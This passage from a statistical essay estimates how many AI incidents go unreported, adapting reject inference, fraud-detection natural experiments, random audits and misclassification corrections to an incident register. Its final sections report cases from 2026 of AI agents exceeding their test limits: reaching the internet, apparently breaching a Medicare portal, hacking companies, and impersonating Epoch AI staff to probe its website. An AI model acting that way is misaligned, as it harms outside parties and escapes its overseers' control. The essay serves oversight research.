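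*Reweighting* uses each accepted applicant to represent the refused ones in the same band. In the safer band each counts as 500/400, or 1.25 applicants, and in the riskier band as 500/100, or 5. The weighted defaults total 20 × 1.25 + 20 × 5 = 125, a rate of 12.5%. These weights serve the same purpose as the 1/e(x) weights for incident reports, but the lender can calculate them because it made the decisions. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that the method assumes the chance of default doesn't depend on whether the lender accepted the loan.

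*Parcelling* allows refused applicants to be riskier than accepted ones with the same score. If the lender assumes they are twice as risky, 10% of the refused applicants in the safer band and 40% in the riskier band would have defaulted, for a total of 170 defaults. The lender labels that many refused applicants as defaulters, chosen at random within each band, and trains a new model on everyone. Across all applicants, the total is now 210 defaults, or 21%. The factor of two is a guess that the lender can't check against the loan records.

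*Self-labelling* trains a model on the accepted applicants and uses its scores to label the refused. The crudest version applies a simple cut-off. At 15%, it labels all 400 refused applicants in the riskier band as defaulters and none of the 100 in the safer band, bringing the total to 440, or 44%. Kozodoi and colleagues developed a more cautious version, building on *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019). It labels only a small, selected group of refused applicants, because they found that labelling everyone added enough noise to make predictions worse.

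### Hand and Henley's objection

The same applications have now produced estimates of 12.5%, 21% and 44%. David Hand and William Henley addressed the general problem in *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993). *Lean Models and Reject Inference* (Banasik and Crook, 2003) summarises their argument as a dilemma. If a single model describes how both accepted and refused applicants repay, the lender can estimate it from the accepted applicants alone, without bias but with some loss of precision. Otherwise, the lender's model is wrong for the refused applicants, and the lender can't tell how to correct it from their characteristics alone.

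The problem usually comes from a factor that influenced the old decisions but is missing from the new model. Suppose a lender used to refuse people with court judgments for debt, and its new model can't use court records. Among applicants with the same income, most of those it refused had judgments and none of those it accepted did. The refused applicants would have defaulted more often than the accepted ones, and no reweighting by income would reveal this.

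Outside information can help. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) cites a study of business leases in which researchers checked how refused applicants had repaid other lenders. With this information, their estimates of the proportion of bad payers were considerably closer to the truth than estimates based on accepted applicants alone.

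### Lenders that accepted nearly everyone

Crook and Banasik had data on 12,208 people who applied to a British lender in 1997. The lender had accepted almost all of them, at some cost, to get unbiased data, and it recorded whom it would normally have refused. A model trained only on the normally acceptable applicants had an AUC of 78.2% when tested on everyone. Training on all applicants raised the AUC only to 78.4%, so reject inference could have improved the model very little. Reweighting lowered the AUC to 77.7%.

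The lender's unusual leniency partly explains the result. Nearly 30% of the people it normally accepted were bad payers, so its records already contained many. Banasik and Crook therefore simulated stricter lenders. A model trained on the best 20% of applicants classified 69.1% of all applicants correctly, compared with 74.4% for a model trained on everyone. Reweighting widened this gap by reducing the first model's figure to 68.5%. It helped slightly when the simulated lender accepted 80% of applicants. An earlier test on the same data by Banasik, Crook and Lyn Thomas used a two-equation model of acceptance and default, and found only a minimal improvement.

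One result is encouraging for anyone with an incident register. When the simulated lender accepted the best 40% of applicants, its model fell about 4.5 percentage points short. Setting the cut-off to match the true proportion of bad payers among all applicants recovered 3.1 of those points without changing the ranking. Most of the shortfall therefore came from not knowing that proportion, the equivalent of prevalence, which the lender could have estimated from a modest random sample.

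Kozodoi and colleagues had a newer test, with 1,967 small loans that the online lender Monedo approved at random in Spain. Of these, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it approved in the usual way. They trained models on the usual loans and tested them on the random ones:

| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC |
|---|---|
| Label all as bad | 66.8% |
| Ignore them | 79.8% |
| Parcelling | 80.4% |
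| Reweighting | 80.4% |
| Selective self-labelling | 81.7% |

Labelling every refused applicant as bad is the opposite error to treating every blank in a register as clean, and it did far more harm than leaving the refused applicants out. The best training method gained about two points, but better evaluation was worth more. Tests on accepted applicants alone misjudged a model's AUC by about 12 points, and a method that also used probable outcomes for refused applicants reduced the error to about one point. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that the improved training would earn about $3 more per loan and the improved evaluation about $29. The loans average $375, and a default loses half the amount due.

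### From refused loans to concealed defaults

An incident register is harder to work with than a lender's files because the analyst can't tell which blank entries are incidents that happened but went unreported. In the lender's files, the missing outcomes are hypothetical, since refused applicants never had a loan, and the analyst can only guess what would have happened. Reweighting also needs a group in which both good and bad outcomes are visible, such as the accepted applicants, and the register has no such group.

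A loan that a bank rolls over to conceal a default is a closer parallel. The bank lends a failing borrower the money to keep up payments on the old loan, so its books show a loan in good standing. The borrower has in effect defaulted, but the bank has a reason to hide it, and an outsider can't tell the loan from a sound one.

The same identity applies to accounting misconduct. Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct*, use the enforcement notices that the SEC publishes about US companies. A company appears in the notices only if it cheated and got caught, and the other companies are not confirmed to be honest. The probability of a notice is therefore the probability of cheating times the probability that cheating is detected.

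### Two equations

James Heckman's 1979 selection model has one equation for whether an outcome is visible and another for the outcome itself. Each includes the effect of unrecorded factors, and these effects may be correlated. For example, a loan officer's unrecorded impression of an applicant may influence acceptance and also predict repayment. An applicant accepted despite a poor score probably made a good impression. The model uses the acceptance equation to estimate how favourable the unrecorded factors were for each accepted applicant, then uses that estimate to correct the repayment equation.

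In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, a Heckman model beat selective self-labelling once a hidden factor overrode more than about 20% of the lender's automated decisions. It performed very poorly when there were few overrides. On the Monedo data, a related model for yes-or-no outcomes, the *bivariate probit*, had an AUC of 74.4%, well below the AUC obtained by ignoring refused applicants.

Heckman's model still requires the analyst to know whose outcomes are visible. *Identification in multivariate partial observability probit* (Poirier, 2014) extends a 1980 model that drops this requirement. The 1980 model has two yes-or-no variables, and the analyst sees only their product. For the register, one variable is whether the deployment had an incident and the other is whether somebody would report it. The product is 1 for a reported incident and 0 for either a clean deployment or a hidden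 positive.

The model gives each variable its own equation and chooses the coefficients that make the observed reports most likely. Estimation is difficult when the same features appear in both equations. The entry on *bivariate probit with partial observability* in the manual for the statistical software Stata warns that such a model is particularly hard to estimate and may not be identified. For example, if large companies have more reports, they may have more incidents or report a larger share of them, and company size alone can't distinguish these explanations.

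#### A variable that changes only disclosure

The analyst needs a variable z that changes the chance of a report but not the chance of an incident. Then

P(S = 1 | x, z) = P(Y = 1 | x) × e(x, z)

Two groups of deployments with the same features x but different values of z have the same incident rate, so dividing one group's report rate by the other's cancels the incident rate and leaves the ratio of their reporting propensities. Economists call z an *exclusion variable* because they leave it out of the equation for the incident. Méango and Mourifié show that without such a variable, the parameters of a related two-equation probit cannot always be uniquely determined, contradicting an earlier claim that the variable was unnecessary.

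However, knowing the ratio by which z raises reporting does not tell us what share of incidents is reported. Suppose z doubles the proportion of internal deployments with a reported incident from 0.5% to 1%. This could mean that 10% of deployments have incidents and the share reported rose from 5% to 10%, or that only 1% have incidents and the share reported rose from 50% to 100%. The data show only that at least 1% of deployments have incidents.

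The estimated prevalence of incidents can depend heavily on the curve assumed for reporting. Suppose internal deployments receive three evenly spaced levels of press coverage, one in ten has an incident at every level, and 5%, 10% and 19% of incidents are reported at the respective levels. Reports then appear for 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.9% of deployments. If the analyst assumes that reporting follows a logistic curve, these three figures imply a prevalence of exactly 10%. A probit curve has almost the same S shape, but its best fit implies that every deployment has an incident. Although wrong, this estimate matches all three figures to within about 0.01 percentage points, and an analyst would need data on millions of deployments to reject it.

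Hahn and colleagues prefer to make the assumption explicit. They estimate the observed rate with a flexible model, then divide it by a range of detection rates based on knowledge of the subject. The data rule out only detection rates lower than the observed rate. On data simulated from a bivariate probit, fitting that probit was much more accurate than their method, but nobody can check whether real misconduct follows one.

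### Tax examiners

Jonathan Feinstein developed *detection-controlled estimation* for records that depend on an inspector. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) was an early application, and *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990) described the method itself. The method uses one equation for whether a violation occurs and another for whether the inspector detects it. The probability of a clean inspection is therefore the probability that there was no violation plus the probability that there was one and the inspector missed it.

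Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, applied the approach to research audits of US tax returns for 1982 and 1985. The model allowed for examiners finding only part of the evasion. The examiners served as the exclusion variable. A taxpayer files before anyone assigns an examiner, so the examiner's skill can't affect the evasion. If some examiners find much more than others on comparable returns, the difference must come from detection. Feinstein estimated a separate effect for 43 examiners in each year and found large differences between them.

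On average, tax examiners detected about half of the evasion, so each dollar they found implied about $1.95 of evasion in total. The tax authority had calculated its own multipliers by re-examining some returns with extra records. The two methods gave estimates of $83.7 billion and $84.9 billion for the total tax gap in 1987.

That agreement is reassuring, but Feinstein warns that the absolute level is the weakest part of the result. If both equations are exponential, the data determine only the product of average evasion and average detection. Other formulas fix the level, in effect by giving the best examiners in the data a high detection rate and measuring everyone else against them. That rate ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the model. In one version, the estimated detection rate was also lower for overstated deductions than for unreported income, although deductions leave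 a paper trail. To address this uncertainty about the level, Feinstein suggested giving a set of reference cases to examiners known to be outstanding.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

If detection is complete for one group, the level no longer depends on a curve. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses an event that brought detection close to complete for one group. Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large US listed companies until it collapsed in the scandal over its client Enron. Its other clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old frauds. Journalists and short sellers were also looking for similar frauds.

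The calculation has three steps:

1. Take frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003.
2. Find the share of companies with such a fraud among 353 former Andersen clients and among 2,404 other large companies.
3. Divide the share for the other companies by the share for the former Andersen clients.

If fraud was equally common in both groups, and scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients, the ratio of the two detection rates is the share of frauds that is normally detected. For frauds detected by auditors, the ratio was 0.29. Auditors detected only 21 frauds, and the ratio implies that seven were at former Andersen clients and 14 elsewhere, since (14/2,404) / (7/353) = 0.29. One fewer fraud detected at the former Andersen clients would have raised the ratio to 0.34.

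Corrections to published accounts, which were far more numerous, gave an estimate of 0.34. Shareholder lawsuits gave 0.47 and SEC enforcement notices 0.52. Dyck and colleagues prefer an estimate of 0.33 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.45), which combines the auditor-detected frauds with the accounting corrections, the two kinds that new auditors were most likely to find.

They tested the assumption of equal fraud in several ways. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients had no more fraud than other companies on any of eight measures. Andersen had more utilities and fewer banks among its clients, but leaving out particular industries barely changed the results. They then repeated the test for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded. The ratios were 0.98 for enforcement notices and 1.12 for accounting corrections, close to the expected value of 1. Shareholder lawsuits gave 0.63, which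 supports the assumption less well, though with only 53 cases it was statistically compatible with 1.

It is harder to believe that the scrutiny exposed every fraud at former Andersen clients, because about a quarter of the clients that changed audit firms kept the same audit partner, who had moved with them. If it exposed only 80% of those frauds, the normal detection rate would be 0.33 × 0.80, or about 0.26. So 0.33 is an upper limit on the normal detection rate, provided that fraud was equally common in the two groups.

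In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing a fraud that later led to a shareholder lawsuit. These frauds are alleged, because the companies settled before a verdict. Dividing by 0.33 gives the main estimate of 10%, with an interval from 7% to 14%. Using the ratio for those lawsuits, 0.47, would give about 7%. The estimate changed considerably before publication, even with an unusually good natural experiment. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), an earlier draft, put detection at a quarter and prevalence at one company in seven.

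### Full scrutiny in the example register

Suppose one outside assessor did the safety checks for 600 of the 6,000 internal deployments in the example register, and then collapsed after a scandal over its own accounts. New assessors review the past year's logs and find incidents at 60 of the 600, or 10%. The other 5,400 internal deployments have the usual 27 reports, or 0.5%. Dividing 0.5% by 10% gives a reporting rate of 5%, so the 27 reports imply 540 incidents, which is the correct number.

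The next table shows how the estimate changes if one of the assumptions fails.

| What happens at the 600 deployments | Incidents found | Estimated reporting rate | Estimated incidents at the other 5,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal risk, and scrutiny finds everything | 60 | 5% | 540 |
| Equal risk, but scrutiny finds only half | 30 | 10% | 270 |
| Twice the risk, and scrutiny finds everything | 120 | 2.5% | 1,080 |

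The reporting rate is also uncertain because of chance. With 60 incidents in one group and 27 in the other, its 95% interval is roughly 3% to 8%.

The 5% reporting rate also applies only to internal deployments. Applying it to the 160 reports from public-facing deployments would give an estimate of 3,200 incidents instead of 400. An analyst would need a separate event to estimate the reporting rate for public-facing deployments.

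### Possible exclusion variables for AI

Reporting laws are the obvious candidate, because they start on known dates and differ between jurisdictions. An analyst could compare similar deployments in two states before and after one of them introduces a duty to report. But a duty to report also gives companies a reason to prevent incidents. Laplante and Rilstone (1996) found both effects among pulp and paper plants in Quebec, where inspections and the threat of inspection reduced pollution and led plants to report their emissions more often.

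Suppose a new law doubles the reporting rate for internal deployments from 5% to 10%.

| Effect on incidents | Report rate before | Report rate after | Apparent change in reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 1.0% | Doubles |
| Fall by a fifth | 0.5% | 0.8% | Rises by 60% |
| Fall by half | 0.5% | 0.5% | None |

In the last row, the law has worked very well, but the analyst would conclude that it did nothing. The bias can also go the other way if legislators act after a run of incidents that was about to end anyway. Dyck and colleagues avoided the problem of deterrence by counting only frauds that had begun before the scandal. An analyst of AI incidents could do the same if a law required companies to disclose past incidents, but not if it covered only new ones. Current laws also have high thresholds, so analysts could use them to estimate the reporting rate only for the most serious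 incidents. Since no law brings complete compliance, even an unbiased comparison would give only the ratio between the reporting rates with and without the law, not the rates themselves.

**Press coverage** is mostly unsuitable because many of the reasons it varies are also related to whether incidents happen. Journalists follow companies that have had incidents before. Attention can make a company more careful, or attract people who try to make its chatbot misbehave. Coverage may even result from the incident, as the tweets in the breach data probably did. Competition from unrelated news is a better variable. An incident in the week of an election is less likely to get an article than the same incident in a quiet week, and the election has no obvious effect on an invoice-sorting tool. It might well affect a chatbot that answers political questions, so the analyst would have to leave such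 systems out. Competing news probably has only a small effect on coverage, and it may only delay many articles. It also gives no information about incidents that no journalist would have heard of in any week.

**Outside monitoring** can increase detection by much more, but the companies that pay for it are unlikely to be typical, and a monitor that raises an alarm may stop an incident before it does harm. Comparing monitored with unmonitored companies therefore can't separate how often incidents occur from how often they are detected. A change in the monitoring itself is more promising. Suppose a monitoring company runs better software on last year's stored logs and finds the 20 incidents its old software had found, plus 12 more. The new software can't have influenced events that were already over, so the old software detected at most 20 of 32 incidents, or 62.5%. This comparison measures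 detection, but not how many of the detected incidents a company would disclose.

The closest equivalent to Andersen would be the sudden failure of a company that tests or certifies AI systems, as in the register example. If a faulty model brings scrutiny to everyone who uses it, those deployments probably had more incidents than others, and the analyst will underestimate the reporting rate. A scandal about the assessor's own finances is less likely to bias the estimate. A regulator can also create the scrutiny itself, without waiting for a scandal, by auditing deployments chosen at random. New assessors also need old records. Companies keep accounts for years, but if deployers delete their chatbot logs after 30 days, new assessors won't find most of the past year's incidents, and the estimated reporting rate will be too high.

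## Checking the estimates by audit

The methods so far all depend on a number that a register of reports can't supply, such as the label frequency, the prevalence or the reporting propensity. A regulator with the power to inspect can estimate these numbers by investigating a random sample of entries with no reported incident. The same sample also shows whether a classifier works, which the usual accuracy figures can't show because they compare its predictions with reports rather than with actual incidents.

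### Accuracy measured against reports

The earlier gap between an AUC of 0.73 against the register's reports and 0.50 against the true statuses illustrates a general problem. According to *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (2022), precision, recall and AUC measured on real positive-unlabelled data indicate how well a classifier predicts the true classes only if SCAR holds.

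Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, show how to correct performance estimates under SCAR. *Recall*, the share of incidents that a rule flags, needs no correction, because if the reports are a random sample of incidents, the rule's recall on the reports, R, estimates its recall on all incidents.

The *false positive rate* is the share of clean deployments that the rule flags. An analyst can see only F, the share of blank lines that it flags, and a share α of those lines are hidden positives. So F = αR + (1 − α) × (false positive rate), which gives

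false positive rate = (F − αR) / (1 − α)

The AUC needs a similar correction. It compares reported incidents with blank lines, but each blank line is a hidden positive with probability α, and under SCAR the reported incident scores higher than a hidden positive only half the time. If A is the AUC measured against reports, the true AUC is (A − α/2) / (1 − α). *Precision*, the share of flagged deployments that had an incident, is πR divided by the share of all deployments that the rule flags.

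In the register α is 8.3% and π is 10%. The table applies the corrections to a rule that flags every public-facing deployment.

| | Measured against reports | Corrected under SCAR | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84% | 84% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 39% | 35% | 40% |
| Precision | 4% | 21% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The corrected figures would be exactly right in World B, where every incident has the same chance of being reported. In the example register, most of them are no better than the uncorrected figures, and the corrected AUC is further from the truth. Jain and colleagues prove that their correction always raises an AUC above 0.5, so a vendor who assumes SCAR could present a score measured against reports as a cautious estimate. Jain and colleagues tested the correction on twelve public datasets, but they drew the labelled positives at random, so SCAR held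 by design.

### A random audit

Suppose the regulator draws 300 of the 9,810 blank lines at random and investigates each one without error. It should find about 25 incidents. Applying that rate, 25/300, to all 9,810 lines gives an estimated 818 hidden positives, and adding the 190 reported deployments brings the total to 1,008. The 95% interval for the total runs from roughly 700 to 1,300, which puts the label frequency between about 15% and 27%. Before the audit, the register was compatible with any total from 190 to 10,000.

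The calculation requires no assumptions about who reports. The estimate is unbiased even if severe incidents are more or less likely to reach the register, because the regulator sampled lines rather than reports. The method needs only a list of deployments and a random draw, but halving the width of the interval takes four times as many audits.

The audit also provides true statuses for testing the classifier. Among blank lines, ranking public-facing deployments first has an AUC of 0.45, and 300 random audits would typically give an interval of about 0.35 to 0.54. This interval is wide, but it excludes the AUC of 0.75 that the SCAR correction produced.

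A regulator under pressure to find incidents may want to audit only the 300 lines that the classifier ranks highest, but this would bias its estimate of hidden positives. In the example register, these lines are all public-facing, and auditing them would find about 19 incidents, fewer than a random audit would. Applying that rate (6.25%) to every blank line gives 613 hidden positives instead of 810, because hidden positives are more common among the blank internal lines (9.5%), which the audit left out. With a good classifier, the estimate would be too high, because incidents would be concentrated in the top-ranked lines. The regulator can't tell whether its estimate is too low or too high without also auditing some of the lowest-ranked lines.

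### Auditing some groups more than others

The regulator can divide the list into groups, called *strata*, and audit some more heavily than others, provided that it fixes each line's chance of selection in advance and no chance is zero. Each incident it finds then counts as one divided by its line's chance of selection. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It uses the same weighting as the 1/e(x) correction for reports, except that here the regulator knows the probabilities because it chose them.

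| | Public-facing | Internal |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 3,840 | 5,970 |
| Audited | 150 | 150 |
| Chance of selection | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Incidents found, on average | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Lines that each one stands for | 25.6 | 39.8 |
| **Estimated hidden positives** | **240** | **570** |
| Reported incidents | 160 | 30 |
| **Estimated reporting rate** | **40%** | **5%** |

The last row gives the reporting propensities that the weighting methods need. Splitting the audits equally between the two groups has little other benefit here. The standard error of the total is about 162, compared with 156 for 300 audits drawn from the whole list, because the groups have fairly similar rates and the equal split under-samples the larger one.

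150 audits of each kind also wouldn't show reliably where to send inspectors, because chance alone could easily produce nine incidents in one group and 14 in the other. The regulator would need about 1,000 audits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 6.25% and 9.5%. But if World B were the real one, the same 300 audits would find about 27 incidents on the public-facing side and three on the internal side. A small audit can therefore show whether the assumption of equal reporting is badly wrong, even when it can't reliably detect a small difference.

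### Verification bias

Doctors usually check the patients who look ill. For example, a man has a biopsy for prostate cancer only if his blood test result is high, so the true condition of men with low results remains unknown. A study that judges the blood test by the biopsied patients alone suffers from *verification bias*.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients who have a scan:

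| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Biopsy found cancer | 50 | 5 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The standard correction, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983, takes the cancer rate among biopsied patients with each scan result and applies it to all patients with that result. The rate is two thirds for abnormal scans and one eighth for normal scans, which gives about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal scans. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. Its estimated *specificity*, the share of healthy patients with a normal scan, rises from 58% to 91%.

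Suppose the regulator audits mostly the lines that the classifier flags, checking 240 blank public-facing lines and 60 internal ones. It finds 15 hidden positives in the first group and about six in the second, so the classifier seems to have flagged 72% of them. Scaling these counts up to the full size of each group gives 240 hidden positives among public-facing lines and 570 among internal ones, which lowers the classifier's share to 30%.

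The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, the decision to verify doesn't depend on the patient's true condition. A tip-off breaks this assumption by sending inspectors to a deployment because it had an incident. The regulator should follow up the tip but leave that visit out of the calculation.

The correction also needs some verified cases in every group. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, repeat the advice to verify a random share of the people who test negative, but their own data show that this is hard in practice. Of 403 participants in a prostate screening study, 221 tested negative on all three tests. Only one of those 221 had a biopsy, and that biopsy was done because software had spotted a lesion on the scan.

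With so few checks, a single case can change the estimate substantially. In the scan example, finding two cancers among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans would give a corrected detection rate of 77%, and finding one would give 87%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening programme with 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had the definitive test. The true AUC was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A regulator that audited only 20 internal lines would have a 13% chance of finding no incident among them, and the formula would then imply that the classifier had found every hidden positive.

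### When the audit is wrong

Real auditors miss incidents and sometimes report ones that didn't happen. Let the audit's *sensitivity*, s, be the chance that it detects an incident that occurred, and its specificity, t, the chance that it clears a clean deployment. If p is the true share of hidden positives among the blank lines, the share of audits that come back positive is

q = s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)

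The first term counts real incidents and the second counts false alarms. Collecting the terms in p gives q = (s + t − 1)p + (1 − t), and therefore

p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978. If s is 0.70 and t is 0.98, the audit should mark about 23 of the 300 randomly chosen lines (7.6%) as positive, of which 17 would be real incidents and five or six would be false alarms. It should also miss seven real incidents.

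| Treatment of the 23 positive audits | Share of blank lines | Hidden positives |
|---|---|---|
| Take them at face value | 7.6% | 747 |
| Divide by the sensitivity alone | 10.9% | 1,067 |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | 8.3% | 810 |

Dividing by 0.70 corrects for the missed incidents but also scales up the false alarms. In this case the raw figure is closer to the truth, because the missed incidents and false alarms partly cancel.

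A single audit result is less reliable than the corrected total. The standard formulas in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* imply that about 76% of deployments with a positive audit really had an incident, and that a deployment that passes still has a 2.7% chance of a hidden one. An analyst who trains a classifier on audit results as if they were all correct is therefore training it on mislabelled cases again.

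#### Measuring the auditors

Even if the regulator knows s and t exactly, the correction widens the interval for the total from 700–1,300 to about 570–1,430. Usually the regulator has to estimate s and t, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a variance formula that accounts for the added uncertainty. If the regulator had tested its auditors on 50 deployments with a known incident and 50 known to be clean, the interval would grow to roughly 310–1,690. Nearly all of the extra width comes from estimating the false-alarm rate on the 50 clean deployments. More than nine in ten blank lines are clean, so a small error in that rate affects far more lines than a similar error in the detection rate.

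A medical example from Edwards and colleagues shows the same weakness. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%. The formula lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. The specificity estimate came from only 32 uninfected people.

The formula can also give impossible answers. If only three of the 300 audits came back positive, it would estimate the share of hidden positives at −1.5%, because the auditors' assumed false-alarm rate alone would be expected to produce six. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, count frequent negative estimates among the formula's main faults. A negative estimate can arise by chance when incidents are rare, but a strongly negative one suggests that the assumed sensitivity or specificity is wrong.

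Edwards and colleagues suspect that the biggest obstacle to using the formula is the lack of good information on sensitivity and specificity. To estimate sensitivity for AI audits, the regulator could include some of the 190 reported deployments in the auditors' caseload, without telling them which, and count how many of the incidents they find. But reported incidents are probably easier to find than unreported ones, so this would overstate sensitivity. Specificity is harder to estimate because the register contains no deployments confirmed to be free of incidents. A second, more thorough team could still remove most false alarms by re-examining every positive audit.

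Sensitivity may also differ between groups. Suppose the auditors detect 90% of public-facing incidents, which leave complaints, but only 50% of internal ones. An analyst who used a sensitivity of 0.70 for both would estimate that 8.1% of blank public-facing lines and 6.7% of blank internal ones were hidden positives. The true figures are 6.25% and 9.5%, so the inspectors would again go to the wrong group.

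### An audit that finds nothing

Suppose a perfect audit of 300 randomly chosen deployments finds no incidents. If 1% of blank lines were hidden positives, this would happen about 5% of the time. The result therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, more than about 98 hidden positives among the 9,810 blank lines, so at least 66% of incidents would have been reported.

If the audit detects only 70% of incidents, the limit rises to about 140. If the auditors are assumed to raise false alarms in 2% of clean cases, a result of zero is suspicious, because 300 audits should produce about six false alarms and would produce none only about once in 400 times. Either the auditors are more careful than assumed or they aren't checking the cases properly.

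An audit that finds no incidents is weaker evidence about incidents that cluster. If one faulty model caused incidents in all 50 deployments it served, and no other deployment had one, a random sample of 300 would miss all 50 about 21% of the time. Auditing by model as well as by deployment would reduce this risk.

### Evidence for an AI audit

An audit's sensitivity depends on which sources the auditor can use. System logs are the most direct evidence, because they may record incidents that nobody noticed. Complaints show harm that the affected person recognised, and insurance claims show harm that cost the policyholder money. Staff can describe failures that they fixed without telling anyone. People outside the company may hold the only record if an agent caused harm on their systems.

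These sources overlap only partly. Wei and Heim describe an emergency-room study in which health workers identified most of the new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers identified others. Collecting reports from many sources can capture most incidents. In aviation, one study estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the US regulator's systems. Most reports came through one central channel, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%.

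Incidents involving internal AI tools have fewer witnesses than bird strikes, so auditors will rely heavily on logs. If the deployer has deleted them, the auditor has no basis for recording "no incident". Suppose that 60 of the 300 deployments have no usable logs, and that the auditors find 20 incidents among the other 240. The share of hidden positives in the sample is 6.7% if none of the 60 had an incident and 26.7% if all of them did. This puts the total for the whole register between about 840 and 2,810, before allowing for sampling error. Leaving out the 60 would give 8.3%, but this assumes that companies with incidents are no more likely than others to delete their logs.

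GovAI recommends specifying which data frontier developers must preserve and requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator. The second proposal would help when evidence comes from a victim, who may know that an agent attacked a website but not who operated the agent.

### Record checks in 2026

The closest things to an audit of AI incidents so far are companies' searches of their own records. Anthropic's review of July 2026, which followed OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, covered 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs in the three incidents mentioned earlier. The review missed the fourth incident, from January, because it left out a batch of transcripts, so reading the included transcripts more carefully would not have helped. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic came across the missing transcripts in August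 while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is encouraging but weak evidence of high sensitivity, since a search that caught only half of such incidents would catch all four one time in 16. The four were also alike in that all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A search for signs of internet access also couldn't be expected to find harm that didn't involve it.

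OpenAI discovered its Australian breach in a similar search. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the company's statement and press reports, the agent reached the portal on 18 June. OpenAI noticed the breach in mid-August, while reviewing older training and test activity because of the Hugging Face break-in. It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Since the company didn't know about the breach for nearly two of those three months, a stricter reporting deadline would have removed only the last few weeks of delay.

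The search's finding is disputed. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that archived copies of the site's code directed visitors to a data source that required no login. The agent may simply have followed the site's instructions. Neither side had released the agent's logs by late September, so outsiders couldn't tell whether listing the case as a hack in a register would be a false positive.

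Other cases surfaced because an outsider knew about them. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during another laboratory's test, and Fischer and Presta recount that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. In October, the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task, and the agents probed the live website of the research group Epoch AI for answers that didn't exist, at one point posing as Epoch staff. Trajectory Labs and Epoch both published accounts, though no regulator required it. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that they did so because each was certain the other would publish. As Neely concedes, two reports are weak evidence for that, and most harm from an internal tool has no outside victim who could publish an account.

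In these searches, developers looked through their own tests, mostly for one kind of failure and after someone outside had asked them to look. None of the searches sampled deployments at random, so nobody can calculate a label frequency from the results.

### Hospitals, nursing homes and the incentive not to look

American health care has a public body that compares providers' reports with independent evidence, which AI lacks. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 study by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, checked whether hospitals' own systems had recorded harm that an earlier investigation had identified. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that hospitals had missed 49% of the 299 harm events found among 770 Medicare patients. A 2012 report had put the share at 86%. Staff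 often knew what had happened but didn't regard it as harm, because the hospital defined harm narrowly.

A second study, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, examined falls that had put residents in hospital. According to NursingHome411's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025), homes did not report nearly 18,400 of 42,000 such falls in a year. The unreported share ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC, so a multiplier estimated in one would have given the wrong total in the other. Homes left out these falls even though the injuries were serious and the law required them to report, so the reporting rate for a chatbot's bad advice is probably no higher.

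The study also compared the missing reports with the fall rates that the government publishes to help families choose a home. Homes with the lowest published rates were the least likely to have reported the falls. Their low rates probably came from not reporting, so a family that trusted the rates might have chosen a home because it had failed to report falls.

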